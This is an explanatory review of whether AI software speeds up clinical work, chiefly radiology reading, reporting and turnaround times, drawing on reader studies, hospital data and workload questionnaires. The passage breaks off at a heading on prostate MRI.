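# Does AI assistance speed up clinical work? Time, workflow and diagnostic quality in reader studies and hospital practice

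## What counts as time saved in clinical work with AI

Clinicians use artificial intelligence (AI) software to mark suspicious spots on medical images, reorder waiting lists, draft reports and write up consultations. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) reports that more than three-quarters of the AI devices the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared are for radiology, the specialty that diagnoses disease from X-rays, CT, MRI and other scans. The number of CT, MRI and similar scans has nearly doubled in a decade while the number of radiologists has barely grown, so hospitals often hope that the software will save time. Some studies report large savings, others no change, and a few report slower work. The results differ partly because the studies involved different tools and patients, and partly because they timed different things.

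### From the scanner to the signed report

For a chest CT scan, a technologist positions the patient and acquires the images, which go to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), the software in which radiologists view scans. The scan waits there in a worklist behind other scans. Later, a radiologist opens it, checks why the patient came and what earlier scans showed, searches the lungs slice by slice, measures anything suspicious, dictates the findings, corrects the text and signs. The doctor who ordered the scan gets the report only after this signature.

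Researchers put their clocks on different stretches of this sequence.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | Radiologist opens the case | Radiologist reaches a decision | The queue, and usually the dictation |
| Reporting time | Radiologist opens the case or starts the report | Radiologist finishes the report | The queue |
| Turnaround time | Scan ends | Report is available | How much of the interval was work and how much was waiting |
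| Cases per shift | Shift starts | Shift ends | How long any one patient waited |

Published studies do not always keep to these definitions. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* (2023), the "reading time" of a chest X-ray ran until the radiologist had transcribed the result, which makes it a reporting time. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation*, timed brain MRI reports from the start of image review to the finished text. They excluded time in the queue, any search for clinical history outside the study materials, and delays in signing. Without AI, their two neuroradiologists reported thirty cases in 43 and 101 minutes, or roughly one and a half and three and a half minutes per case. Hong and colleagues also cite a time-and-motion study of brain MRI in which the interval from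 opening to signing was 10 to 18 minutes. A tool that saves thirty seconds per case would cut the shortest of these times by about a third, but the 10-to-18-minute interval by 5% or less.

Time saved on one measure can also fail to show up on another, because waiting often makes up most of the turnaround time. Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging*, tabulate an American study by Batra and colleagues of software that moves suspected lung clots up the worklist. Radiologists spent about 26 minutes reading a scan that showed a clot, both before and after the software arrived, but the turnaround time fell from 60 minutes to 48. Conversely, a radiologist who cuts a five-minute reading to four takes one minute off an hour's turnaround, plus whatever the shorter readings ahead of that scan take off its wait.

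More of the saving is lost between reporting time and cases per shift, because radiologists also do other work. Langlotz averaged two observational studies and estimated that radiologists spend 66.7% of their time performing and interpreting examinations. The rest goes on things such as choosing scan protocols, talking to colleagues and personal time. Cutting interpretation time by a quarter would therefore free about a sixth of the day, and only if the tool covered every type of scan. In Norway's breast centres, two radiologists read each screening mammogram, so replacing one of them with AI would halve the screen-reading. According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (2026), this would have only a low to moderate impact on the radiologists' overall workload, because each reading takes 30 to 60 seconds and screen-reading is only part of their job.

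*At RSNA, radiologists ask where AI actually saves time* (Hagland, 2026) reports a talk at the 2026 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) in which Stacy O'Connor of the University of Rochester said that shorter scans do not guarantee more patients. One London department in the talk fit in four to six more outpatient scans a day. In other departments, the time saved helped technologists finish on time, but the number of appointments stayed the same.

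### Where the AI comes in

The time a tool can save depends on when its output appears in the workflow. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance for makers of detection software, lists the timing of the output and the number of marks among the factors that may affect clinicians' performance.

In concurrent reading, the AI's marks are on screen from the start. They can shorten the search, and also the measuring if the software does that, but the radiologist has to look at each mark. In second reading, the radiologist completes an unassisted reading and then calls up the marks. This will almost certainly add time unless the radiologist hurries the first pass, knowing that the marks will follow. The argument for second reading is that a second look may improve quality by catching what the first one missed.

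Reviews of software that looks for lung nodules, small spots that may be early cancers, found effects in the same direction. Ewals, van der Wulp and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*, found six studies with usable times. Concurrent reading shortened reporting time by 11.3 to 30%, and second reading lengthened it by 11 to 26%. In the two studies that compared both modes, readers found about two percentage points more of the nodules with second reading.

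The size of the difference is much less certain. Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, pooled reading times in a review of only seven studies, which accepted studies of both older and newer nodule software. Second reading added 77.5 seconds per case and concurrent reading saved 11.4 seconds, but neither result was statistically significant. The interval around the concurrent figure runs from about eight minutes saved to about eight minutes lost, which is too wide to be useful to a department. Two studies in Wenderott and colleagues' table timed the extra look on its own. Tchou and colleagues (2010) measured 23 seconds on top of a mammogram reading of just under two minutes, and Wittenberg and colleagues (2012) 22 seconds on top of a 75-second chest CT reading.

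Concurrent reading also requires the AI to finish before the radiologist does. Antonopoulos writes in the RSNA's bulletin that in a large hospital roll-out, only one in five AI results was available before reporting. A department in that position bought the AI for concurrent reading but is using it as a second reader or ignoring it.

Triage software moves suspicious scans to the top of the list or sends an alert, but every scan still needs reading. In Langlotz's model, triage therefore cuts interpretation time by only 1%. To reduce dictation, a language model can draft the report, which the radiologist then has to check against the images and edit. Langlotz assumes a 20% gain here, with a range of 10 to 30%, based partly on a published 15% gain for plain X-rays and partly on personal judgement. Outside radiology, the nearest equivalent is the AI note-taker, or ambient scribe, which records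 a consultation and drafts the clinical note. It may shorten the typing after the visit, but the clinician has to proofread the draft.

### The accounting rule

The same sum applies to all of these tools:

*net time saved = time removed from the automated steps − time spent opening, checking, dismissing and copying the AI's output*

John Mongan, a radiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, put this rule to colleagues at the RSNA meeting on 1 December 2026. Hagland reports him as saying that when a computer takes over a task under supervision, it creates another for the supervisor, though people often assume any AI tool will improve efficiency. The radiologist may have to open a second system, decide whether its result belongs in the report and then type it in. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Langlotz similarly complained that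 detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down because someone has to sort the true detections from the false.

AI can easily go from saving time to adding it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a chest CT takes 300 seconds to read without AI, and AI marks shown during the read save 45 seconds of searching and measuring. Opening the AI's output takes 10 seconds, and copying a genuine finding into the report takes 8. Checking and dismissing each false-positive flag, a mark on something that is not the disease, takes 12 seconds.

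- With one false-positive flag per scan, the added work is 30 seconds and the radiologist saves 15.
- With two, the added work is 42 seconds and the saving shrinks to 3.
- With three, the added work is 54 seconds and the radiologist loses 9.

The software breaks even on time at 2.25 false-positive flags per scan. Over a shift of forty scans, it saves ten minutes if it raises one false flag per scan and adds six minutes of work if it raises three, even if it finds the same number of real nodules in both cases. The saving could become a loss if the manufacturer makes the software more sensitive, or if a hospital's patients have more scars and old infections.

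The rule counts only time, so careless reading can count as time saved. A radiologist who dismisses flags without looking at them spends perhaps one second on each, while a careful colleague spends twelve. A radiologist who stops searching because the AI marked nothing also finishes sooner.

Real measurements roughly follow the pattern in the example. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, eleven radiologists reported 18,680 chest X-rays, with the AI results visible for two months and hidden for two. When the AI found nothing abnormal, seeing its result cut the average time from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds. When it flagged something, the time was about the same (18.4 seconds without the result and 18.6 with it). The overall saving was 1.5 seconds per X-ray, and it would presumably have been smaller in a clinic with sicker patients.

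Even software from the same company can save time in one setting and add it in another. In *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray* (2022), the median reading time at health-screening centres rose from 14 to 19 seconds after they introduced Lunit's chest X-ray software. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) tested a Lunit product in a Singapore hospital, and the median time from opening an X-ray to finalising the report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. A second program there turned the AI's findings into a structured report, so there was far more time to save than in a 14-second reading.

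The Singapore radiologists still had to check the AI's findings, and they struck out at least one in 46.7% of cases. The gain should also be discounted somewhat, because the same radiologists had reported the same X-rays only four weeks earlier and the two sessions took their time stamps from different systems. Sridharan and colleagues also report a more dramatic fall in mean "turnaround time", from 876 to 82 minutes, but they measure it from the start of the radiologist's reading session and warn against comparing it with ordinary turnaround times.

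*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) examines AI that replaces the second of two human readers. At one centre this removed 23,019 of 46,038 human readings, but it raised the number of arbitrations, in which a further review settles a disputed case, from 891 to 2,158. The analysis assumes that an arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings, so the 1,267 extra arbitrations take the time of 6,335 readings and reduce the saving from 50% to 36%. The saving would disappear only if an arbitration took about eighteen times as long as a reading. At a second centre, which already arbitrated every recall, arbitrations rose by only 22% and the saving was 44%. Different people may do the readings and the arbitrations, so one group can gain time while another loses it.

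### Two reviews from 2024

Two reviews of this literature in 2024 gave different impressions. In *Impact of human and artificial intelligence collaboration on workload reduction*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) gathered 36 studies and calculated that concurrent AI cut reading time by 27.2% (95% confidence interval 18.2 to 36.2%). Sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that readers caught, rose by 12% in relative terms, while specificity, the share of healthy cases that they correctly cleared, held steady. Chen and colleagues urged caution because the studies varied widely in results and quality.

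Wenderott and colleagues found 33 studies that timed clinical tasks. Work took less time with AI in 22 of them, and the reduction was statistically significant in 13. Eight showed no reduction. In the other three, clinicians consulted the AI after their normal reading, which was bound to add time. But when Wenderott and colleagues pooled the comparable studies in three meta-analyses, none showed a significant effect. The differences, measured in standard deviations with negative numbers meaning faster work with AI, were −0.60 for reading CT scans, −0.04 for colonoscopy and 0.03 for the turnaround of scans that the AI had flagged for a brain bleed.

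These null results are weaker evidence than they may appear. The interval around the CT figure runs from −2.02 to 0.82, which is compatible with a large saving or a substantial delay, and the figure rests on four studies that disagreed sharply. Among the review's CT detection tools, the effect on time ranged from a 22% saving in Yacoub and colleagues' concurrent readings to an 18% increase, not statistically significant, among the residents in Mueller and colleagues' study, where radiologists chose how to use the tool. An average over such different ways of working is a poor guide to any of them. The review's terms can also confuse readers, because Wenderott and colleagues use "second reader" both for AI that clinicians see during the reading and for AI that they consult afterwards.

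The 67% is weak too, because it counts studies without regard to their size and mixes reading times with queue times, colonoscopy times and the time taken to outline organs for radiotherapy. Seventeen studies did not explain how they obtained their times, and more than half of the 48 in the full review had a declared or potential conflict of interest. Later reviews have the same problems. *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging* (2025) has a nearly identical tally, with 22 of 31 studies reporting better efficiency, seven no change and two a loss. For prostate cancer, *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists reporting times that fell from 170 to 66 seconds in one study, barely changed in another and rose from 4.03 to 4.66 minutes in a third. The definitions of reporting time were too inconsistent to pool the results.

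The two 2024 reviews also drew on different kinds of study. Wenderott and colleagues included only studies of AI in routine care and excluded experiments. Chen and colleagues looked for studies that compared reading time, or the number of readings, before and after the introduction of AI, a criterion that reader studies can meet. In a reader study, clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases with and without the tool. The organisers can load the AI's output in advance, phone calls don't interrupt the readers, and the readers may not have to write a full report. The result therefore includes most of the time that the AI removes but leaves out much of the time that it adds. If reader studies made up a good share of Chen and colleagues' 36 studies, the 27% would be closer to the first term of the accounting rule than to the net saving that a hospital could expect.

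## Timing readers in experiments: breast ultrasound, chest X-ray and liver CT

Reader studies are still useful because they can detect differences of a few seconds that variation between patients and between radiologists would hide in hospital records. Most use a multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) design, in which several clinicians each interpret the same cases, once with the AI's output and once without it.

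### How the design works

Radiologists work at very different speeds, and some cases take far longer than others. If one group read with AI and another without it, a few quick readers in the AI group could make the software seem to save time even if it didn't. When every reader reads every case with and without AI, researchers can compare each reader's times on the same case.

Comparing radiologists with themselves gives a much more precise estimate of AI's effect on reading time. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. One check used only the first block of cases each radiologist read, so it compared different people. The standard error of the AI's effect on time (a measure of how far chance could have moved the estimate) was 15.9 seconds in that check and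 2.3 seconds in the main analysis, which also compared radiologists with themselves. The main analysis had seven times as many readings, but that alone would have cut the standard error by a factor of only about 2.6.

Radiologists who read the same case twice may remember a tumour from the first reading and not have to search for it in the second. Researchers therefore leave a gap between the readings, called a washout, usually of two weeks or more, and shuffle the cases before each session. Shuffling makes it harder to recall a case from its neighbours, and it stops the same cases from always falling at the end of a session, when readers are tired. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether a two-week washout had worked. Radiologists moved their answers towards the AI's predictions when these were on screen, but not towards predictions they had seen in an earlier session. This test doesn't rule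 out that they remembered the X-rays themselves.

A washout period does little to remove the effect of practice. Readers get faster as they learn an unfamiliar screen, so if the AI readings always come second, that learning looks like time saved by the AI. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' designs, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in four sessions, each with a mixture of AI and unaided readings. Without AI, they were about 45 seconds faster per X-ray in the second session than in the first, and 80 seconds faster by the fourth. The average reading in the experiment took under three minutes. If all the unaided readings had been in the first session and all the AI readings in the second, an AI with no effect on speed could have appeared to save 45 seconds per X-ray.

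Counterbalancing corrects for practice effects. Half of the readers start with the AI and half without it, so practice speeds up both conditions by about the same amount. Health Imaging's *Detection system helps radiologists quickly, more accurately spot major findings* describes an earlier chest X-ray study that used a randomised crossover for this reason. Previous studies had asked radiologists to read the same images one way and then, soon afterwards, the other, and the investigators thought this would bias the comparison.

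Studies that time readers also need to define when timing starts and stops. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the workstation started timing when a case appeared and stopped when the reader submitted a decision. The interval includes drawing a box around the lesion and scoring it, but not writing a report. *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI* (Yoon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) timed liver CT readings with a digital stopwatch.

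If a reader takes a phone call with a case open, a simple timer keeps running. Researchers can give readers a pause button, count only active time, discard readings over some limit, or cap long times. Agarwal and colleagues recorded active time and also capped it, replacing the longest 5% of times with the value at the 95th percentile. Researchers should fix the rule before they see the results, because a few very long readings can change the answer. Kwon and colleagues give no rule for pauses in their main text, and their results show why one would have helped.

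### Breast ultrasound: from 15% to 66% faster

Kwon and colleagues tested Vis-BUS, commercial software that draws a box around a suspicious lesion and scores it from −100 (definitely benign) to +100 (definitely malignant). Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer, Barreleye. Six radiologists read 258 breast ultrasound examinations, half of them cancers, without AI. After a two-week washout, they read the same examinations in a new order with AI.

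The median time fell from 6.0 to 3.0 seconds and the mean from 28.0 to 9.5 seconds, but the results for individual readers look quite different.

| Reader (years of experience) | Median without AI (s) | Median with AI (s) | Estimated saving per case (s, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (17) | 9 | 3 | 5.7 (3.6 to 8.6) |
| 2 (1) | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.2 (0 to 0.4) |
| 3 (14) | 5.7 | 5.2 | 0.4 (−0.3 to 0.8) |
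| 4 (38) | 3.6 | 2.7 | 0.8 (0.5 to 1.1) |
| 5 (1) | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.5 (0.4 to 0.7) |
| 6 (1) | 2.1 | 2.2 | 0.2 (0 to 0.4) |

The last column compares reading times for the same case, so it may differ from the gap between the two medians. On either measure, five of the six readers saved less than a second per case, and Reader 1 saved almost six. Kwon and colleagues write that the medians fell by one to two seconds for most readers, which doesn't match their table.

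The same experiment can therefore yield very different headlines. The last three rows below come from simple arithmetic on the readers' medians.

| Summary | Without AI (s) | With AI (s) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all readings | 28.0 | 9.5 | 66% |
| Pooled median, as published | 6.0 | 3.0 | 50% |
| Average of the six readers' medians | 4.3 | 2.9 | 33% |
| Midpoint of the six readers' medians | 3.3 | 2.6 | 23% |
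| Average of the medians without Reader 1 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 15% |

The mean is high because a few readings took very long. A quarter of Reader 1's unaided readings lasted more than 40 seconds, while with AI three-quarters took four seconds or less. If the other five readers had averaged ten seconds without AI, Reader 1 would have needed to average nearly two minutes for the overall mean to reach 28 seconds.

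The published pooled median of 6.0 seconds cannot be the median of all the unaided readings, because at least half of them would have had to last six seconds or more, and at most 42% could have. Readers 4, 5 and 6 finished at least three-quarters of their cases in less than six seconds, Readers 2 and 3 had medians below six seconds, and Reader 1 finished a quarter of the cases within four seconds. Kwon and colleagues may have pooled the times in some other way. Oddly, the table also gives Readers 2 and 6 the same estimated saving with the same interval, but a p-value below 0.001 for Reader 2 and 0.7 for Reader 6.

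For a department that pays for total hours, the mean is the more useful summary, because the total is the mean multiplied by the number of cases. Going by the means, an average reader needed two hours for the 258 cases without AI and 41 minutes with it. Going by the typical saving of half a second per case, AI saved that reader about two minutes. The larger saving is right if Reader 1 spent the long readings studying difficult lesions, but wrong if Reader 1 was on the phone or still learning the software. It is impossible to tell which from the times, because the unaided session always came first.

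The AI may also have changed how Reader 1 made decisions. With the AI, Reader 1 caught more cancers (96.9% against 90.7%) but cleared fewer benign lesions (63.6% against 75.2%). Across all six readers, neither sensitivity nor specificity changed significantly, but the readers' scores separated cancers from benign lesions slightly better with the AI.

### Analysing skewed times

The standard remedy for times like these is a mixed-effects model of the logarithm of the reading time:

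*log(time) = baseline + b × AI + c × period + reader effect + case effect + random error*

Here *AI* is 1 for an assisted reading and 0 for an unaided one, and *period* is 0 for the first session and 1 for the second. The logarithm shortens the long tail of reading times, so one five-minute reading no longer outweighs a hundred short ones. The reader and case effects account for differences in reader speed and case difficulty. A good version of the model also lets the effect of AI vary between readers. The interval around the average effect then correctly widens if one reader saves six seconds and the others save almost nothing.

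The coefficient *b* is easiest to understand after raising *e* to the power *b*, which gives the ratio of assisted to unaided reading time. A ratio of 1 means no change. If *b* is −0.22, the ratio is 0.80, so an assisted reading takes 80% as long as an unaided one. If the interval around *b* runs from −0.40 to −0.05, the ratio lies between 0.67 and 0.95, a time saving of 5 to 33%.

Dividing each reader's median time with AI by their median time without it gives a rough idea of what such a model might give for the breast ultrasound study. The ratio is 0.33 for Reader 1, between 0.75 and 0.91 for Readers 2 to 5, and 1.05 for Reader 6. The average on the log scale is 0.73, or 0.85 without Reader 1. Using the log scale reduces Reader 1's influence but doesn't remove it.

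Kwon and colleagues instead tested the times with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired readings. Pooled over all readers, the test treats 1,548 pairs as independent, although they come from only six people. The p-value below 0.001 is good evidence that these six readers were faster in the second session, but it is little guide to how much a seventh radiologist would gain. Their analysis of diagnostic performance did treat both readers and cases as samples from a larger population.

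The model's ratio describes a typical reading better than it describes total hours, so a hospital planning its staffing should also look at mean reading times. The model can separate the effect of AI from the effect of practice only if some readers started with the AI. In the breast ultrasound study, every AI reading was in the second session, so the model cannot separate *b* from *c*.

Kwon and colleagues acknowledge the order effect but defend the fixed order, partly because it prevents exposure to the AI from contaminating the unaided readings. This is a reasonable worry, but Agarwal and colleagues found no sign of such contamination after two weeks, and they did find a large practice effect. At least for measuring reading time, the fixed order therefore seems a greater risk than contamination.

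### Chest X-ray: a small delay and some uneven savings

Agarwal and colleagues used X-rays of 324 past patients at Stanford. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 research model that gives a probability for each of several findings, such as fluid around the lungs. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. The researchers used three designs:

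- In the no-repeat design, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 under each of the four conditions, and never saw a patient twice.
- In the four-session design, 33 radiologists in Vietnam read the same 60 patients four times, at least two weeks apart, until they had read every patient under every condition.
- In the AI-last design, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI and then the same 50 with it.

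The server recorded active time and clicks. The researchers set no time limit and did not explicitly tell the participants about the recording. People who know they are being timed may hurry, so the recorded times are probably closer to the participants' usual pace. The companies paid most of them by the case, which rewards speed, but such companies also pay this way for ordinary work.

Readings took 154 seconds with the X-ray alone, and the AI's predictions added 5.9 seconds, or about 4% (95% interval roughly 1.3 to 10.5 seconds). This estimate leaves out the design in which radiologists saw the AI last, because practice had made them faster by then. The breast ultrasound study also showed readers the AI last, but with a washout period in between.

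Agarwal and colleagues have revised the paper several times, and their description of this result has changed more than the result itself. In the June 2023 version, with 180 radiologists, they estimated a delay of 6.75 seconds on a base of 157.6 seconds, also about 4%. They called it a "non trivial increase" and counted it as an argument against giving radiologists AI assistance. In the current version, revised in November 2025, they describe the times with and without AI as similar and assign both the same cost of $10 per patient.

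Both descriptions are defensible. The six-second delay is statistically significant in the main analysis, but it costs about 36 cents at the $3.60 a minute that the current version uses for radiologists' time. When Agarwal and colleagues also controlled for the session and for each patient's place in the sequence, the estimate fell to 4.5 seconds with a standard error of 3.1, which is compatible with no delay. A time saving of more than about two seconds looks unlikely.

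This AI could save little time because it did not mark the image, measure anything or write any text. The radiologists still had to examine the X-ray and enter a probability for each finding on a slider, and they also had to consider the AI's numbers. AuntMinnie's *AI improves chest x-ray interpretation in real-world study* describes a reader study in which an AI worked with reporting templates and radiologists saved 3.9 seconds per report. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the extra seconds did not lead to better diagnoses on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants.

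A newer experiment found larger time savings, but only for some readers. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* reports a 2026 study by Lemke and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich. Five radiologists with one to six years of experience read the X-rays of 1,200 consecutive patients five times, once without AI and once with each of four commercial programs. The sessions were 14 days apart, and the cases were in random order.

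Three of the five radiologists read significantly faster with AI, saving a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case. Four felt more confident. Overall accuracy did not improve, and for fluid around the lungs and for lung nodules, several combinations of reader and program were less accurate because of extra false positives. EMJ reports the savings but not the unaided reading times, so it is hard to tell what share of reading time was saved.

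The split between readers matters more than the size of the savings, because a department can't assume that its radiologists would resemble the three who sped up. With five readers and four programs there are twenty combinations, and a few would look impressive or alarming by chance. The Munich study took patients as they came, so its mixture of normal and abnormal X-rays is closer to ordinary work than the mixture of cases in the breast ultrasound study.

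### Liver CT: the task matters more than the software

Yoon and colleagues asked how much the time savings depend on what the radiologist has to report. Their software, DUOnco for Liver, outlines spots in the liver and displays their size and location. Its maker, Guerbet, funded the study and employs one of the researchers. Three senior radiologists and three juniors still in fellowship training each read CT scans of 277 patients with colorectal cancer, which often spreads to the liver.

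Each radiologist read the scans in four sessions, four to eight weeks apart. In two sessions they reported every liver lesion, with and without AI. In the other two they reported only lesions that might be metastases, again with and without AI. Yoon and colleagues give these median times:

| Task | Readers | Without AI (s) | With AI (s) | Typical change per case (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report all lesions | All six | 38 | 30 | −8.5 |
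| | Senior | 29 | 24 | −5.0 |
| | Junior | 50 | 35 | −12.5 |
| Report only suspicious lesions | All six | 18 | 17 | −2.5 |
| | Senior | 10 | 12 | +0.5 |
| | Junior | 38 | 29 | −10.0 |

The last column is the Hodges–Lehmann estimate, a kind of median of the changes in individual cases. The choice of summary again affects the result. When the radiologists reported only suspicious lesions, the overall median fell by one second, while the Hodges–Lehmann estimate of the change was 2.5 seconds. Neither number describes the juniors or the seniors well, because the juniors saved about ten seconds and the seniors took slightly longer.

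The accounting rule from the previous section explains most of this. The readers had to record the size and location of each lesion they reported, and the software supplied both. Only 324 of the 989 lesions in the scans were metastases, and most of the rest were harmless cysts. The software therefore saves a lot of measuring for a radiologist who reports everything, but much less for one who reports only suspicious lesions and still has to look through a second, annotated set of images. Yoon and colleagues suggest that this extra checking slowed the senior readers, who needed only ten seconds to begin with.

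Practice may explain some of the gap between seniors and juniors. The seniors did the all-lesion sessions first, so they had already read every scan twice when they began the suspicious-only sessions. The juniors did the suspicious-only sessions first, without having seen the scans before.

Narrowing the task saved more time than the AI did. Without AI, the median reading time fell from 38 seconds to 18 when the radiologists could ignore harmless lesions, but their sensitivity for metastases also fell, from 68.0% to 62.5%. With AI, the narrower task took 17 seconds and sensitivity was 66.8%, not significantly different from the 67.8% they achieved with AI when reporting everything. If this holds up, AI may save time mainly by letting radiologists ignore harmless lesions without missing many more metastases. It is unclear whether referring doctors would accept reports that leave out cysts.

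### From the experiment to the clinic

Even a well-designed reader study measures work under unusual conditions, including an unusual mix of cases. Researchers often include a higher proportion of disease than usual, because a representative sample would contain too few cancers to measure accuracy. Most screening scans are normal, but every examination in the breast ultrasound study contained a lesion, and Kwon and colleagues told the readers that about half were malignant.

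This could bias the estimated time saving in either direction. False-positive flags take up a larger share of the work when disease is rare, so an enriched study may overstate the saving. But where the saving comes only from normal scans, as in the hospital chest X-ray study described earlier, an enriched set would understate it.

Readers in experiments also work without interruptions or software failures, unlike readers in hospitals. In the liver study, a research assistant processed the scans in advance, and Yoon and colleagues excluded 15 patients whose scans the software could not analyse. A hospital can't exclude these patients, so someone has to notice the failure and read the scan in the usual way. The readers in the study also looked at only one phase of the CT scan and did not have to check the rest of the abdomen or compare earlier scans.

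Mistakes in an experiment have no consequences for patients, which could make readers quicker to accept the AI's answer, a laboratory effect. In 33 breast ultrasound cases that the AI got wrong, the median number of readers who were right fell from three of six without AI to two with it, a possible sign of automation bias. But readers may also take more care than usual because they know that researchers will mark their answers. Agarwal and colleagues found no discernible difference in accuracy between their participants and the radiologists who had originally reported the same X-rays at Stanford, so the participants seem to have made a normal effort.

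Despite normal effort, the unaided readings took about two and a half minutes, compared with 13 to 18 seconds per X-ray in the hospital study. Much of the difference presumably comes from the sliders, which required far more data entry than a short dictated report. The 4% delay therefore can't be assumed to hold for a 15-second reading. Savings need similar caution. Kwon and colleagues note that a complete breast ultrasound examination, including the scanning and the report, usually takes 10 to 15 minutes. Even their headline saving of three seconds is at most half a percent of that.

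Finally, researchers don't agree on what to time. *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 23 studies, included reporting time among its main outcomes, but only a minority of the studies measured it. The unaided time for a prostate MRI was 157 seconds in one study and 423 in another, a difference far larger than most of the time savings researchers attribute to AI. For one study, the review gives only one time, 351 seconds, with no unaided time for comparison.

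The review's abstract reports that AI reduced reporting time by up to 56%, which matches a study in which the time fell from 423 to 185 seconds. The abstract leaves out the study in which reporting took longer with AI, as well as a larger reduction of 61% in another study.

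## Asking readers whether they felt rushed: a whole-body MRI study

Researchers usually give clinicians a questionnaire to find out whether extra time spent with AI felt like careful work or like falling behind, since timing alone can't show this. The most common is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart's group at NASA's Ames Research Center developed in the 1980s. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies, 16 of which used NASA-TLX or a questionnaire derived from it.

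### Six scales and two ways to score them

Hart and Staveland (1988), in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, define workload as the burden on a person of reaching a given level of performance. Two radiologists who read the same scan equally well can therefore have different workloads. After a task, the person marks a point on each of six lines, and researchers convert the marks into scores from 1 to 100.

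| Scale | What the person rates | A high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering, searching | Demanding |
| Physical demand | Pushing, pulling, turning, controlling | Demanding |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure from the pace of the task | Frantic |
| Performance | Success in the task, and satisfaction with it | Poor performance |
| Effort | How hard the person had to work, mentally and physically | Hard work |
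| Frustration | Insecurity, irritation and stress, as against contentment | Frustrated |

The original question on temporal demand is how much time pressure the person felt from the speed of the task, and whether the pace was leisurely or "rapid and frantic". Many researchers now use a shorter version about how hurried or rushed the pace was.

The original scoring method weights each scale by how much it contributed to the workload. The person compares all fifteen possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5.

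*weighted score = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15*

Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings, which gives the raw score. Here is an example with invented ratings from a radiologist who reads one set of scans without AI and another with it:

| Scale | Weight | Rating without AI | Rating with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 70 | 50 |
| Physical demand | 0 | 10 | 10 |
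| Temporal demand | 4 | 60 | 80 |
| Performance | 2 | 30 | 30 |
| Effort | 3 | 60 | 60 |
| Frustration | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| **Weighted score** | | **58.0** | **56.7** |
| **Raw score** | | **45.0** | **45.0** |

The raw score doesn't change, even though the radiologist found the work with AI much easier mentally and much more rushed. The weighted score falls slightly, but it would have risen from 57.3 to 58.7 if the radiologist had given temporal demand a weight of 5 and mental demand a weight of 4. Anyone who wants to know whether a tool makes clinicians feel rushed therefore needs the temporal demand ratings themselves.

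It is unclear whether weighting the ratings is worth the extra effort. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, looked at 29 studies that compared raw and weighted scores and found the raw score sometimes more sensitive, sometimes less and sometimes equally sensitive. Scores from different studies are also hard to compare, because some researchers add the ratings instead of averaging them. Gong and colleagues list a study of eight psychiatrists with a total score of 461, which only makes sense as a sum.

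### What a hurriedness rating can show

A temporal demand rating measures how rushed the work felt, which can change independently of reading time. If a tool puts twenty marks on a scan, a radiologist who works through all of them may take longer than usual and still feel rushed, because there is more to get through. Another tool might shorten the reading time while the pace still feels leisurely.

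Feeling rushed can also affect reading time. Hart and Staveland warn that people who think their workload is excessive may act as though they are overloaded, even when the task is easy. They may drop parts of the task, respond quickly or accept a lower standard. A radiologist who feels rushed could therefore save time in ways a department would not want.

Workload ratings are most useful for comparing one person's experience of similar tasks. There is no objective amount of workload to check them against, and Hart wrote in 2006 that researchers were still a long way from a general threshold for "too high". Hart also warns of context effects, in which a very different task changes how people rate the one right after it.

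The questionnaire gives reasonably consistent results. When Hart and Staveland repeated a test after four weeks, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.83. But people gave ratings about seven points higher on a computer than on paper, so a hospital that switched from paper to computer between its "before" and "after" surveys could easily record an apparent rise in workload. The scales also overlap. In Hart and Staveland's validation study, temporal demand correlated at 0.66 with effort and 0.58 with mental demand. Hart thinks this simply shows that all the scales measure aspects of the same thing.

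### A first attempt with prostate MRI

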